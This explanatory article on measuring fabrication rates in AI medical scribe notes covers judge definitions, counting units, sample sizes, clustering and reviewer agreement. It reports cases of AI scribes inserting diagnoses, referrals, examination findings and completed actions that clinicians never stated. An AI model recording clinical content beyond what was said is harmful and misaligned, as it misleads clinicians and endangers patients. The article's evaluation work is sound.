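The researchers told the first judge to flag anything that nobody had directly stated, which gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. They told a second judge to accept reasonable medical inferences, which gave a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

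The paper sorts claims into tiers:

| Tier | What was said | What the note says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Direct statement** | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| **2a. Paraphrase** | "Pain after every meal" | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| **2b. Equivalent drug name** | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| **3. Inference** | Burning upper abdominal pain, takes antacids | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
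| **4. Speculative overreach** | No family history | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| **5. Contradiction** | Denies alcohol | An alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

The example for tier 4 is really a contradiction. The paper gives a better example elsewhere, a family history of colorectal cancer that has no basis in the transcript.

Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the literal judge's extra flags came from the design of the test, not from errors in the notes. They are clearly right about many of those flags. The literal judge flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used its brand name, Zestril. The researchers also warn that training scribes against a literal judge may produce notes that leave out necessary medical reasoning.

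The evidence that 9.1% is the right figure is much weaker. The paper comes from the research group of a company that sells documentation software and so has an interest in a definition that produces low rates. The group also changed several things at once. The second judge had new instructions and a knowledge base of medical terms and drug names, and it checked for support in facts from every section of the note. That last change fixed a simple defect in the first judge, which could flag a line in the plan about a penicillin allergy because the allergy itself belonged to a different section.

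In the paper's worked example, the second judge reversed ten of the first judge's flags. Five of those flags were on paraphrases or drug names, and five were on inferences. If that split held across all 100 visits, a judge that accepted paraphrases but rejected inferences would report a rate of about 22%. The researchers picked the examples, so the real figure could differ noticeably from 22%, but it would probably fall between their two results.

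The judge and the human annotators match only in their average rates. If the annotators flag 10 claims in 100 and the judge flags 9, they may not have flagged any of the same claims. The paper does not report how often their flags agreed, how many annotators took part or what instructions they followed. Annotators told to accept reasonable inferences would probably flag claims at close to the second judge's rate for that reason alone.

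### A diagnosis the doctor never made

The visit behind the worked example shows what the second judge accepted. A man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts him on a drug to protect his stomach and orders several tests, including one for a bacterium that causes ulcers. When the man asks whether it is serious, the doctor replies that they need to do some tests.

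The assessment in the note begins "Peptic ulcer disease", without "likely" or "possible", and also lists reflux disease. The second judge accepted both diagnoses. The doctor never mentioned a specialist referral, but the judge accepted the note's suggestion to consider one because guidelines recommend it. The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress". The paper justifies this by the patient's normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript mentions vital signs. Elsewhere the note gives the patient a smoking history of 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years), although he said only that he smoked for about 15 years.

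The ulcer diagnosis is a reasonable guess about the patient, but it misreports what the doctor decided. Later readers will take the assessment as the doctor's conclusion, and this doctor had chosen to wait for the tests. The referral has the same problem. If guidelines are enough to support an action that nobody mentioned, some of the referrals and blood tests in the Ontario audit might not have counted as fabrications either.

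Plausible inferences can also do harm. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) describes a consultation about a cough and several other symptoms, in which the doctor diagnosed diabetes insipidus, a disorder of the body's water balance. The generated summary added that the cough was probably a secondary symptom of the underlying condition. The doctor had not said this, and a clinician who believed it might not look for a separate lung problem.

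In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the outpatient trial that produced the 47% survey figure, a medical officer complained that the AI scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, reports a government review in which users said that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not identified.

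Regulators draw a similar line. The TGA, Australia's medical device regulator, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records, transcribes and translates, and adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is likely to be a device. The MHRA similarly describes a non-device scribe as one not meant to provide information beyond what the clinician and patient discussed. These rules classify products by their purpose and don't specify how to count errors. Still, a vendor that sells its scribe as a plain summariser has little basis for objecting if a hospital counts the diagnoses it adds as fabrications.

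A fully literal rule is too strict. *AgenticSum* (2026) tells annotators to treat any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or medical knowledge as unsupported. Reviewers then don't have to agree on what is reasonable, but on a strict reading the rule would flag "emesis" when the patient said "vomiting", because it takes medical knowledge to know that the two mean the same thing. A better approach is to accept translations into medical terms and equivalent drug names, and to count inferences separately so that readers can include them in the fabrication rate or leave them out.

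### Degrees of support and importance

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, sets out a scale of this kind. Abridge sells AI scribes, and the paper is its own account of its internal guidelines. A claim may be directly supported by the transcript, reasonably inferred from it, questionably inferred from it, not mentioned in it, or contradicted by it. An inference is reasonable if most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone, and questionable if other interpretations are also plausible.

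As an example of a reasonable inference, Abridge describes a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Most clinicians would probably accept this inference, but doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome, and may check HbA1c in those patients too. The company acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about where reasonable inference ends.

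The white paper also reports that Abridge's software caught 97% of the confabulations in an internal test, against 82% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. It does not specify which of the five categories count as confabulations, or how often the software flagged sound claims. Both figures measure error detection in test material, so neither is a fabrication rate for finished notes.

Abridge grades severity separately, as major, moderate or minimal. Other review standards build importance into the definition, so minor inventions are never counted. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that act as doctors in online consultations, defines severe hallucinations as definite, unsupported claims about the patient that involve times, counts, measurements, test results or details of medication, with explicit exemptions for some of these. A similar rule for notes would be quick to apply and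 would concentrate on details that reviewers can check, but it would miss an invented appendectomy.

The case for an importance threshold is that clinicians have little time and some errors hardly matter. If a patient says his pain started "yesterday" and the scribe writes the wrong calendar date, the mistake may change nothing, but in another patient it could affect whether a treatment is still safe to give. Of the 44 findings that Fox and colleagues grouped as invented calendar dates, their review panel rated 2 as highly important, but 12 fell into the most serious category of a separate scale for clinical severity.

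A threshold also removes errors before anyone can check the decision. Fox and colleagues used a language model to propose 13,678 possible errors, then dropped 7,780 of them before review based on the model's own importance ratings. They did not audit the ones they dropped. Recording every unsupported statement and grading its severity afterwards takes longer, but it lets readers apply a different threshold.

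### A specimen codebook

A codebook turns these choices into instructions and labels. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) sorts unsupported content into conditions, procedures, medications, times, locations, numbers and names. Annotators choose the most specific label that fits, and if they are unsure, they choose whichever comes first on the list. Labels like these show what a scribe gets wrong, but "unsupported procedure" could mean an invented operation or a planned X-ray recorded as done. To compare review standards, reviewers also need to record why a statement lacks support.

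Suppose the man with the twisted ankle comes back a week later because it still hurts. The scribe has access to his chart, and the clinic has a complete recording of the visit. The draft contains 40 statements, of which 34 repeat what someone said. Whether the other six count as fabrications depends on the codebook.

The strict rule accepts a statement only if someone said it, or something with the same meaning, during the visit. The lenient rule also accepts facts from the chart, inferences that most clinicians would make, and customary phrases that fit the conversation. Under both rules, a plan does not count as a completed action, and a correction replaces the original remark. Both rules count fabrications regardless of importance, so reviewers grade severity separately.

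| Statement in the draft | What happened | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lateral ankle swelling" | He said the outside of his ankle was puffy | Sound | Sound |
| "Ankle sprain" | The doctor wanted an X-ray before naming a cause | Fabricated | Sound: inference |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | He chatted normally, and nobody remarked on it | Fabricated | Sound: customary phrase |
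| "History of high blood pressure" | Nobody mentioned it, but it is in his chart | Fabricated | Sound: chart |
| "X-ray performed" | The doctor ordered an X-ray for the next day | Fabricated | Fabricated: plan |
| "Ankle strapped" | The doctor suggested strapping it, then decided against it | Fabricated | Fabricated: retracted |
| **Rate for the whole note** | | **5 of 40 (12.5%)** | **2 of 40 (5.0%)** |

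"Strict" here means strict towards the note. Fox and colleagues use it for the opposite, an instruction to reject a flag whenever the note is defensible. Their results changed several-fold when they relaxed that instruction, so anyone comparing two "strict" rates needs to read the instructions behind them.

Reviewers using this codebook could still disagree about whether most clinicians would call the injury a sprain. But if they record the reason for each decision, an analyst can calculate both rates without asking them to read the note again.

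## Choosing the unit and the number of notes

Under the codebook's strict rule, 5 of the 40 statements in the ankle draft are fabrications, a rate of 12.5%. The share of notes with a fabrication is 100%, because this draft is the only note counted. Both figures are correct, but they use different units. The unit is what an evaluator counts in the denominator, and it also determines how many notes the evaluator has to review.

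### Sentences, claims, data elements and notes

A sentence is a convenient unit because anyone can see where it starts and stops. But one sentence can contain several clinical claims, which *CuraView* allows for in its scoring. For example, "Ankle swollen and tender, X-ray arranged, advised to rest" contains four. If only the tenderness is invented, a reviewer counting sentences flags the whole line, while one counting claims flags a quarter of it.

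A data element is a field that the evaluators define in advance, such as the name or strength of a medicine. Menz and colleagues used this unit for their medication histories. The 36 wrong entries their scribe made when using video were 1.7% of the data elements, but they could have affected up to 36% of the histories. Fixed fields make omissions easy to count because a reviewer can see a blank. They are less suitable for counting fabrications because an invented statement that fits none of the fields is not counted.

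Evaluators who count by note record only whether each note contains any fabrication. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety check for medical summaries, does this from sentence labels, counting a document as positive if at least one of its sentences is unsupported.

Suppose reviewers find 60 fabricated claims in 100 notes. The claims appear in 43 sentences across 28 notes, and 15 of the claims fill fields on a list of 12 data elements per note.

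| Unit | Fabricated | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | 60 | 5,800 | 1.0% |
| **Data element** | 15 | 1,200 | 1.3% |
| **Sentence** | 43 | 2,900 | 1.5% |
| **Note** | 28 | 100 | 28% |

A scribe's style can change some of these rates even when the number of fabrications stays the same. A draft with one fabrication in 20 sentences has a rate of 5%. If the scribe adds 20 accurate sentences such as "No fever", the rate halves, but the clinician has to find the same fabrication among twice as many sentences. Such padding does not change the share of notes with at least one fabrication, but in that measure a note with ten fabrications counts the same as a note with one.

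The averaging method can also change the result. If one note has 2 fabrications in 10 claims and another has none in 90, the mean of the two notes' rates is 10%, but the rate across all the claims is 2%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reports its claim rates as means over 100 transcripts, so they may differ from the share of all claims that the judge flagged.

A clinician about to sign a draft will probably find the share of notes with fabrications and the average number per note most useful. A developer looking for the cause of errors needs the rate per sentence or per claim. An evaluator can serve both by publishing the raw counts, including the number of encounters.

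### Where the 1.47% comes from

The lowest published figure comes from a study in which Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, most of them from the public PriMock dataset. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, changing the instructions or the workflow between experiments. The resulting 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 per note.

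The researchers recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 for each note they checked. As the group grew, a short online course replaced individual tuition, and doctors had to answer a questionnaire correctly before they could take part. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and labelled it a hallucination if the transcript contained no evidence for it. They also labelled a transcript sentence an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. If they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

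The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. Of the 191, 82 added information that was not in the transcript, 56 negated a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. The doctors also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

There were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, a ratio of nine to one. The ratio between the two percentages is only a little more than two to one because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, while the omission rate is a share of the much longer transcripts. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 16.7%), but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

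The 1.47% also pools experiments that produced notes in different ways, so it isn't the rate of any one scribe. In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Its 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, which is 28% of the study's total from less than 6% of its notes. Experiment 11 produced three hallucinations. Experiment 15 tested whether the model could repair a note that already contained errors. In Experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

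All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor, and took their baseline instructions from its product. They therefore had an interest in a low rate, though they published their worst experiment. They conclude that careful engineering can bring error rates below those of humans, citing an earlier finding of 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. Experiment 8, one of their two best, had only 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. But with minor omissions included, it had 84 omissions, or 3.4 per note, which is not far below the human figure of 4.

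### From sentences to notes

If each sentence independently has a probability *r* of being fabricated, the chance that a note of *s* sentences contains no fabrications is (1 − *r*)^*s*. The expected share of notes with at least one fabrication is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*s*. For *r* = 0.0147 and *s* = 29, this is about 35%. A vendor could therefore use the same drafts to advertise that fewer than 2% of its sentences contain hallucinations as a critic could use to warn that a third of its notes do.

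The share of notes that contain a fabrication depends strongly on note length. At the same fabrication rate per sentence, 20% of notes with 15 sentences would contain a fabrication, compared with 59% of notes with 60 sentences.

Sentences in a note are rarely independent. If the scribe mistranscribes a drug's name, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan. Fabrications therefore cluster, and a given number of them affects fewer notes than if they were spread evenly. The 191 hallucinated sentences in the study by Asgari and colleagues could have affected as many as 191 notes (42%), if no note had more than one, or as few as 7, if every sentence in those notes was hallucinated.

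Experiment 5 shows the effect on a small scale. About 89% of its notes would contain a hallucination, compared with 28% of the other notes, if its notes were of average length, the other notes shared a single rate, and sentences were independent within each experiment. The overall share would then be 31% instead of 35%, only because one set-up was worse than the others.

The three-product audit by Fox and colleagues is a stronger example, although its findings include omissions as well as fabrications. They confirmed 618 findings in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note. If the findings were spread randomly across the notes, about 66% of notes would have at least one. Only 31.3% did, and one note had 18.

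Some of that clustering comes from counting the same error more than once. Fox and colleagues searched every note 12 times for different kinds of mistake, and two searches could find the same mistake. When a language model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. If those were spread at random, they would affect 37% of notes, which is much closer to the observed 31.3%. A cruder grouping by similar wording left between 352 and 529 errors, which would affect 46% to 61% of notes. Errors seem to cluster in these notes, but how strongly depends on what counts as a separate error.

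### When the sample contains no fabrications

The true fabrication rate may be above zero even if an evaluator finds no fabrications in 100 notes. If the rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing 100 clean notes, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

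Under this rule, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent items without a single severe hallucination to support a claim of less than one in 100,000, like the one from Pieces Technologies. In the Ontario test, a product could have at most two clean notes, for which the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 78%.

The usual formula for a confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the observed rate is zero or close to it. At zero, the standard error is also zero, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluator were certain. With one affected note in 100, the formula gives an interval from about −1% to 3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for independent observations. The Wilson interval for one note in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

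### How many notes to review

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² independent observations. If the expected rate is 1.5% of sentences, a margin of 0.5 percentage points requires about 2,270 sentences, and a margin of 0.15 percentage points requires about 25,000.

Stevenson (2021) warns in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that formulas and software often don't make clear whether the margin of error is absolute or relative. A margin of half a percentage point around a rate of 1.5% is an absolute error of 0.005 but a relative error of one third. Someone who enters 0.005 into a calculator that expects a relative error will get a sample size of about ten million sentences.

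At 29 sentences per note, 2,270 sentences would fill only 78 notes. But 29 sentences from one note carry less information than 29 sentences from different notes, for the same reason that the fabrications pile up. Animals in a herd present vets with the same problem, and Stevenson's solution is to multiply the sample by a design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ

Here *b* is the number of sentences per note and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar sentences in the same note are. It is 0 if a fabrication in one sentence does not change the probability of fabrication in the others, and 1 if every note is either entirely fabricated or entirely free of fabrication. With *b* = 29 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 2.4. The evaluator then needs about 5,450 sentences, or roughly 190 notes.

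| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0 | 78 |
| **0.05** | 2.4 | 188 |
| **0.08** | 3.2 | 254 |
| **0.20** | 6.6 | 517 |

These figures assume that all notes are the same length. Stevenson also gives a version for clusters of unequal size. If the standard deviation of note length is half the mean, the number of notes needed rises from 188 to about 216.

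The intraclass correlation is hard to know in advance, but published intervals can give a rough estimate. The design effect is the ratio of the variance with clustering to the variance without it. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a paper on Australian general practice, gives the formula for the correlation as (design effect − 1) / (average cluster size − 1).

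Fox and colleagues report that their review panel confirmed 10.48% of 5,898 possible errors. The 95% interval is 8.9% to 12.1% when they allow for clustering by consultation, and 9.72% to 11.29% when they don't. The first interval is about twice as wide, so the design effect is about 4. With an average of 42 possible errors per consultation, the intraclass correlation is about 0.08. This correlation is for the panel's decisions about possible errors, not for fabricated sentences, but it suggests that 0.05 is a reasonable guess and may be a little low.

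Even a correlation of 0.05 noticeably lowers the share of notes affected. Under a beta-binomial model, a standard way to let the rate vary from note to note, a sentence rate of 1.47% would affect about 23% of 29-sentence notes instead of 35%.

An evaluator could reduce the reading by checking only ten sentences from each note. The design effect would fall to 1.45, and about 3,300 sentences would be enough, but they would have to come from 330 notes. This saves less work than it seems, because the reviewer still has to listen to each encounter. The evaluator also could not determine how many notes contain a fabrication.

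If the main result is the share of notes affected, evaluators need to recalculate the sample size with the note as the unit. Estimating a share near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 notes from separate encounters. Samples of this size are expensive, so some evaluators combine a small human review with a much larger automated one.

### Intervals that keep each encounter together

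The analysis also has to allow for clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter when a language model answers several questions about each passage of text. On one reading test, allowing for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On another, the ratio was only 1.10. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

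The same advice would help readers of clinical studies. The 12,999 sentences in the study by Asgari and colleagues come from 450 notes, but those notes come from far fewer conversations. The PriMock dataset has only 57 consultations, and the researchers' method required each new experiment to use the same transcripts as its baseline. The last experiment used another dataset, but even if that added 25 consultations, the 1.47% is based on at most 82.

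A bootstrap can handle this structure. The analyst draws 190 encounters at random, with replacement, from a sample of 190, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All the notes and sentences from an encounter stay with it. The analyst calculates the fabrication rate in the new sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, includes a function that resamples whole clusters this way.

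Fox and colleagues used 10,000 draws of whole consultations, because each consultation had produced about four notes. This hardly changed the interval for the share of notes affected, which was 27.0% to 35.6%, compared with 27.6% to 35.3% when the notes were treated as independent. The difference can be much larger when each encounter contributes dozens of items, as the panel's results show.

Resampling whole encounters can give intervals that are too narrow when a study is small. In simulations with up to 100 observations, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither Miller's clustered standard errors nor an ordinary bootstrap gave wide enough intervals for clustered data. Only a Bayesian model that let the rate vary between clusters did well at every sample size. If a sample contains no fabrications, every bootstrap sample drawn from it also contains none, so the interval again has no width.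 A bootstrap over encounters is probably good enough for 190 notes with about 80 fabricated sentences, but the Bayesian model is safer for 20 notes with 8 fabricated sentences.

Keeping encounters together can also help a buyer who plays the same visits to two scribes. Some visits are hard for both scribes, and calculating the difference visit by visit cancels out this shared difficulty. If the two rates have equal standard errors and the scribes' results on the same visits have a correlation of 0.5, then by Miller's formula the difference between the rates has half the variance it would have with separate visits for each scribe.

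### Oversampling risky visits

An evaluator may want extra telephone visits in the sample, since scribes can invent examinations in those notes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 telephone visits and 9,000 in-person visits a month, and the evaluator reviews notes from 100 of each. The evaluator finds fabrications in 40 telephone notes and 20 in-person notes. The raw rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, but telephone visits make up half the sample and only a tenth of the clinic's visits.

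Each telephone note in the sample stands for 10 visits, and each in-person note for 90. With these weights, the estimate is (40 × 10 + 20 × 90)/10,000, or 22%. For a sentence rate, the analyst applies the same weights to the counts of fabricated and total sentences. A bootstrap should resample telephone and in-person visits separately and apply the weights each time.

Oversampling widens the margin of error on the 22% to about 7 points, compared with just under 6 for a simple random sample of 200 visits. However, that random sample would include only about 20 telephone visits, too few to say much about them.

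An unweighted pooled rate depends on the mix of notes the researchers chose. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes affected was 43.4% for one set of recorded consultations, 28.3% for another, and 18.3% and 13.5% for two sets of invented scenarios. Weighting the four sources equally would lower the overall figure from 31.3% to about 26%. Weighting the products equally would raise it to about 35%, because the scribe with the lowest rate supplied half the notes. Fox and colleagues warn that their pooled figure does not estimate the rate for any wider population of consultations.

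Weighting also requires random selection within each group. If clinicians send in the drafts that looked suspicious to them, nobody knows how many ordinary drafts each one represents, so weighting cannot correct the result.

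## Running the review: what chart abstraction research teaches

Once an evaluator has drawn a sample of notes, people have to read them. Medical researchers have done similar work, called chart abstraction, for decades. Trained people search patients' records for particular facts and enter them on a research form. For example, a team studying heart attacks might ask nurses to go through 500 charts and write down when each patient first received aspirin. *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records* (Zozus, Pieper and colleagues, 2015) includes interpreting and categorising in its definition of abstraction, so abstractors need judgement.

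An abstractor starts with a question and searches the chart for the answer, while a reviewer of AI drafts starts with a statement in the note and searches the recording for its basis. Both jobs are long, repetitive searches in which it is easy to miss something, and researchers have measured how often abstractors miss things.

### How often abstractors make mistakes

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. Chart abstraction had a pooled error rate of 6.57% of fields, with a 95% interval of 5.51% to 7.72%. When one person typed data from a completed form into a database, the rate was 0.29%. Most abstraction errors therefore seem to come from finding and interpreting the facts rather than typing them.

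Error rates for chart abstraction ranged from 0.7% to 27.8%. Too few papers described their methods for the researchers to explain the spread, but some of it probably comes from how teams counted errors. One team may count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while another allows a few days either way. Garza and colleagues warn that such choices can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. They also suspect that published rates are too low, because teams with bad results are less likely to report them.

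If reviewers of AI notes misjudged 6.57% of sentences, they would make about 66 mistakes in 1,000 sentences, which might contain only 15 fabrications. The comparison is loose because a fact buried in a thick chart may be harder to find than the basis for a sentence in a ten-minute recording, and most of these abstractors worked without electronic forms that flag implausible entries. Still, an evaluator who expects a fabrication rate of 1% or 2% can't assume that the reviewers' error rate is much lower.

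### The procedure, step by step

*Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a good example of a carefully controlled review. Staff at 30 American sites abstracted the charts of about 1,800 newborns with opioid withdrawal, recording up to 312 fields for each.

The team first wrote a guideline for the abstractors. The equivalent for AI notes is the codebook. An evaluator should try it on a dozen notes from outside the sample and settle any cases it doesn't cover before the review starts, because a rule added after the eightieth note will not have been applied to the first 80.

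Next, the reviewers practise, ideally on notes from simulated visits. The training doesn't have to remove every disagreement. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) describes training that aimed to eliminate disagreements caused by misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record, leaving only differences of opinion. By that standard, two reviewers of the ankle note could still disagree about whether "Ankle sprain" is a reasonable inference, but both should notice that the doctor had ordered the X-ray for the next day.

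Reviewers should not know what the evaluator hopes to find or which scribe wrote each note. The evaluator can remove product names, put all the notes into the same layout and mix in some that clinicians wrote. This blinding is rarely complete, since a reviewer may recognise phrases that one scribe often uses. The evaluator should also assign notes to reviewers at random. Otherwise the strictest reviewer might get most of one scribe's notes and make that scribe look worse than it is.

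With a standard form, reviewers answer the same questions about every statement: whether the recording supports it, at what point, and, if it doesn't, which codebook reason applies and how serious the error is. Having to enter a time for each supported statement makes it harder for reviewers to skim.

Some notes then need a second, independent review. In the newborn study, a second abstractor repeated the first three cases at each site and one random case from every 25 after that, without seeing how the first abstractor had found the data. In a sample of 190 AI notes, one in 25 would be only about eight notes. Together, they would contain three or four fabricated sentences on average, which is too few to show whether the reviewers agree about fabrications.

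Software compared the two abstractors' entries and listed 2,394 differences. Coordinating centre staff reviewed each one with both abstractors, who checked the chart. The first abstractor had made an error in 573 of them (24%). In the rest, the first abstractor's entry matched the chart, so counting every difference as a first abstractor's error would have made their error rate look about four times as high as it was.

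An adjudicator of AI notes should likewise return to the recording instead of choosing the more persuasive reviewer. The evaluator should keep the reviewers' original verdicts, since measuring agreement requires them. Adjudicating a random sample of the sentences on which the reviewers agreed also helps, because if both passed an invented "Chest clear", nobody would otherwise look at it again.

The last step is to watch for drift, a gradual change in how reviewers apply the rules. Someone who flags "Alert, in no acute distress" in the first 20 notes may tire of it and let it pass in the last 20. If the reviewers read one product's notes first and another's later, drift will look like a difference between the products, so the evaluator should shuffle the notes. Mixing a few early notes back in later shows whether a reviewer still gives the same verdicts. In the newborn study, a site with an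 error rate above about 5% had to repeat the check on three more cases. If it failed again, its abstractors had to retrain and pass another check before they could continue.

The study's final error rate was about 1.2% of all fields, or 3.0% of the fields that contained data. The higher figure is less than half the pooled 6.57%, and the rate fell by about half a percentage point with each successive check. However, the study had no comparison group of sites working without the training and checks. Only sites with many cases reached the later checks, so some of the improvement could reflect which sites were left.

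Training alone is unlikely to keep reviewers accurate. Zozus and colleagues found 292 factors in the literature that could affect abstractors' accuracy, and concluded that a team also has to monitor accuracy during the work. Experienced abstractors they surveyed also named interruptions as a factor, which none of the 155 articles in their review had mentioned.

### How often researchers report these steps

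Many published chart reviews contain little evidence that researchers followed this procedure. *Chart reviews in emergency medicine research* (1996) examined 244 chart reviews published in three emergency medicine journals from 1989 to 1993.

| Step | Share of chart reviews that reported it |
|---|---|
| **Defining the variables** | 73% |
| **Training the abstractors** | 18% |
| **Using standard forms** | 11% |
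| **Monitoring the abstractors** | 4% |
| **Blinding them to the hypothesis** | 3% |
| **Testing agreement statistically** | 0.4% |

The last figure represents a single paper. Ten years later, papers more often reported standard forms and agreement between abstractors. But of 79 chart reviews that six emergency medicine journals published in 2003, only 4% reported blinding, and fewer than half met 7 of the 12 criteria that assessors applied. Agreement between the assessors ranged from 57% to 95% depending on the criterion, although they were only checking what a paper reported about its methods. Another survey of the same field, *The quality of medical record review studies*, found that 10% of papers reported a sample size or power calculation.

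Researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, but readers can't tell. Review methods also vary among studies of AI scribes. Asgari and colleagues used training, double review and adjudication, while the physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot checked their own drafts without blinding.

### Measuring agreement when fabrications are rare

Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 1,000 sentences. Each flags 20, and they have 10 flags in common.

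| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer flags** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First reviewer passes** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers give the same verdict on 980 of the 1,000 sentences, so their raw agreement is 98%. This figure is high mainly because neither of them flagged 970 of the sentences. Half of each reviewer's flags are on sentences that the other passed.

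Cohen's kappa is a statistic that tries to remove the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged the same number of sentences at random. The probability that both would flag a given sentence is 0.02 × 0.02, and the probability that both would pass it is 0.98 × 0.98, so *p*ₑ is their sum, 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192/0.0392, or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

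Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of sentences that the reviewers flag. The reasoning is that reviewers agree by chance only when they guess, and that they probably guess little when nearly every item falls into one category. With *q* = 0.02, chance agreement is only 0.0392, and AC1 is about 0.98.

Kappa and AC1 differ here because fabrications are rare. If each reviewer had flagged 500 of the 1,000 sentences and they had still agreed on 980, both statistics would be 0.96. With only 20 flags each, kappa treats most of the agreement on unflagged sentences as expected by chance, while AC1 counts it as agreement beyond chance.

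That credit makes AC1 a poor guide to whether reviewers can recognise a fabrication. If each reviewer flagged 20 sentences at random, they would share fewer than one flag on average. Their raw agreement and AC1 would still both be about 96%, but their kappa would be zero.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common fabrications are as well as on how good the reviewers are. If two independent reviewers each had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, their kappa would be about 0.63 when half the sentences were fabricated, but about 0.29 when 1.5% were. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore reflect how often the scribes fabricate rather than how well the reviewers detect it.

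Publishing the four counts in the table along with the agreement on flagged items is more informative. This agreement is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both reviewers, which here is 20/40, or 50%. The same calculation for passed sentences gives 99%. Both reviewers flagged 10 of the 30 sentences that at least one of them flagged. Even if the sentences are independent, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 19% to 51%, so a small double review can't measure agreement on fabrications precisely.

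None of these statistics measures accuracy. In their 2023 review, Garza and colleagues point out that agreement can differ substantially from accuracy, and that without a gold standard a researcher can count discrepancies but not errors.

### Why one reviewer overcounts a rare event

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. Such estimates rely on physicians who read the charts of patients who died and judge whether better care would have saved them. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested such judgements in a 2001 study of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals, in which more than one physician reviewed many of the charts.

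The reviewers rated 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, which was close to earlier findings. But in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the reviewers did not, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. After adjusting for this inconsistency and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good health with optimal care.

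A hypothetical set of 100 deaths shows how inconsistent reviewers inflate the count. Suppose 75% of physicians would call each of 2 deaths preventable, but only 8% would say the same of each of the other 98.

| Who decides | Counted among the 2 | Counted among the 98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 1.5 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| **Majority of three** | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
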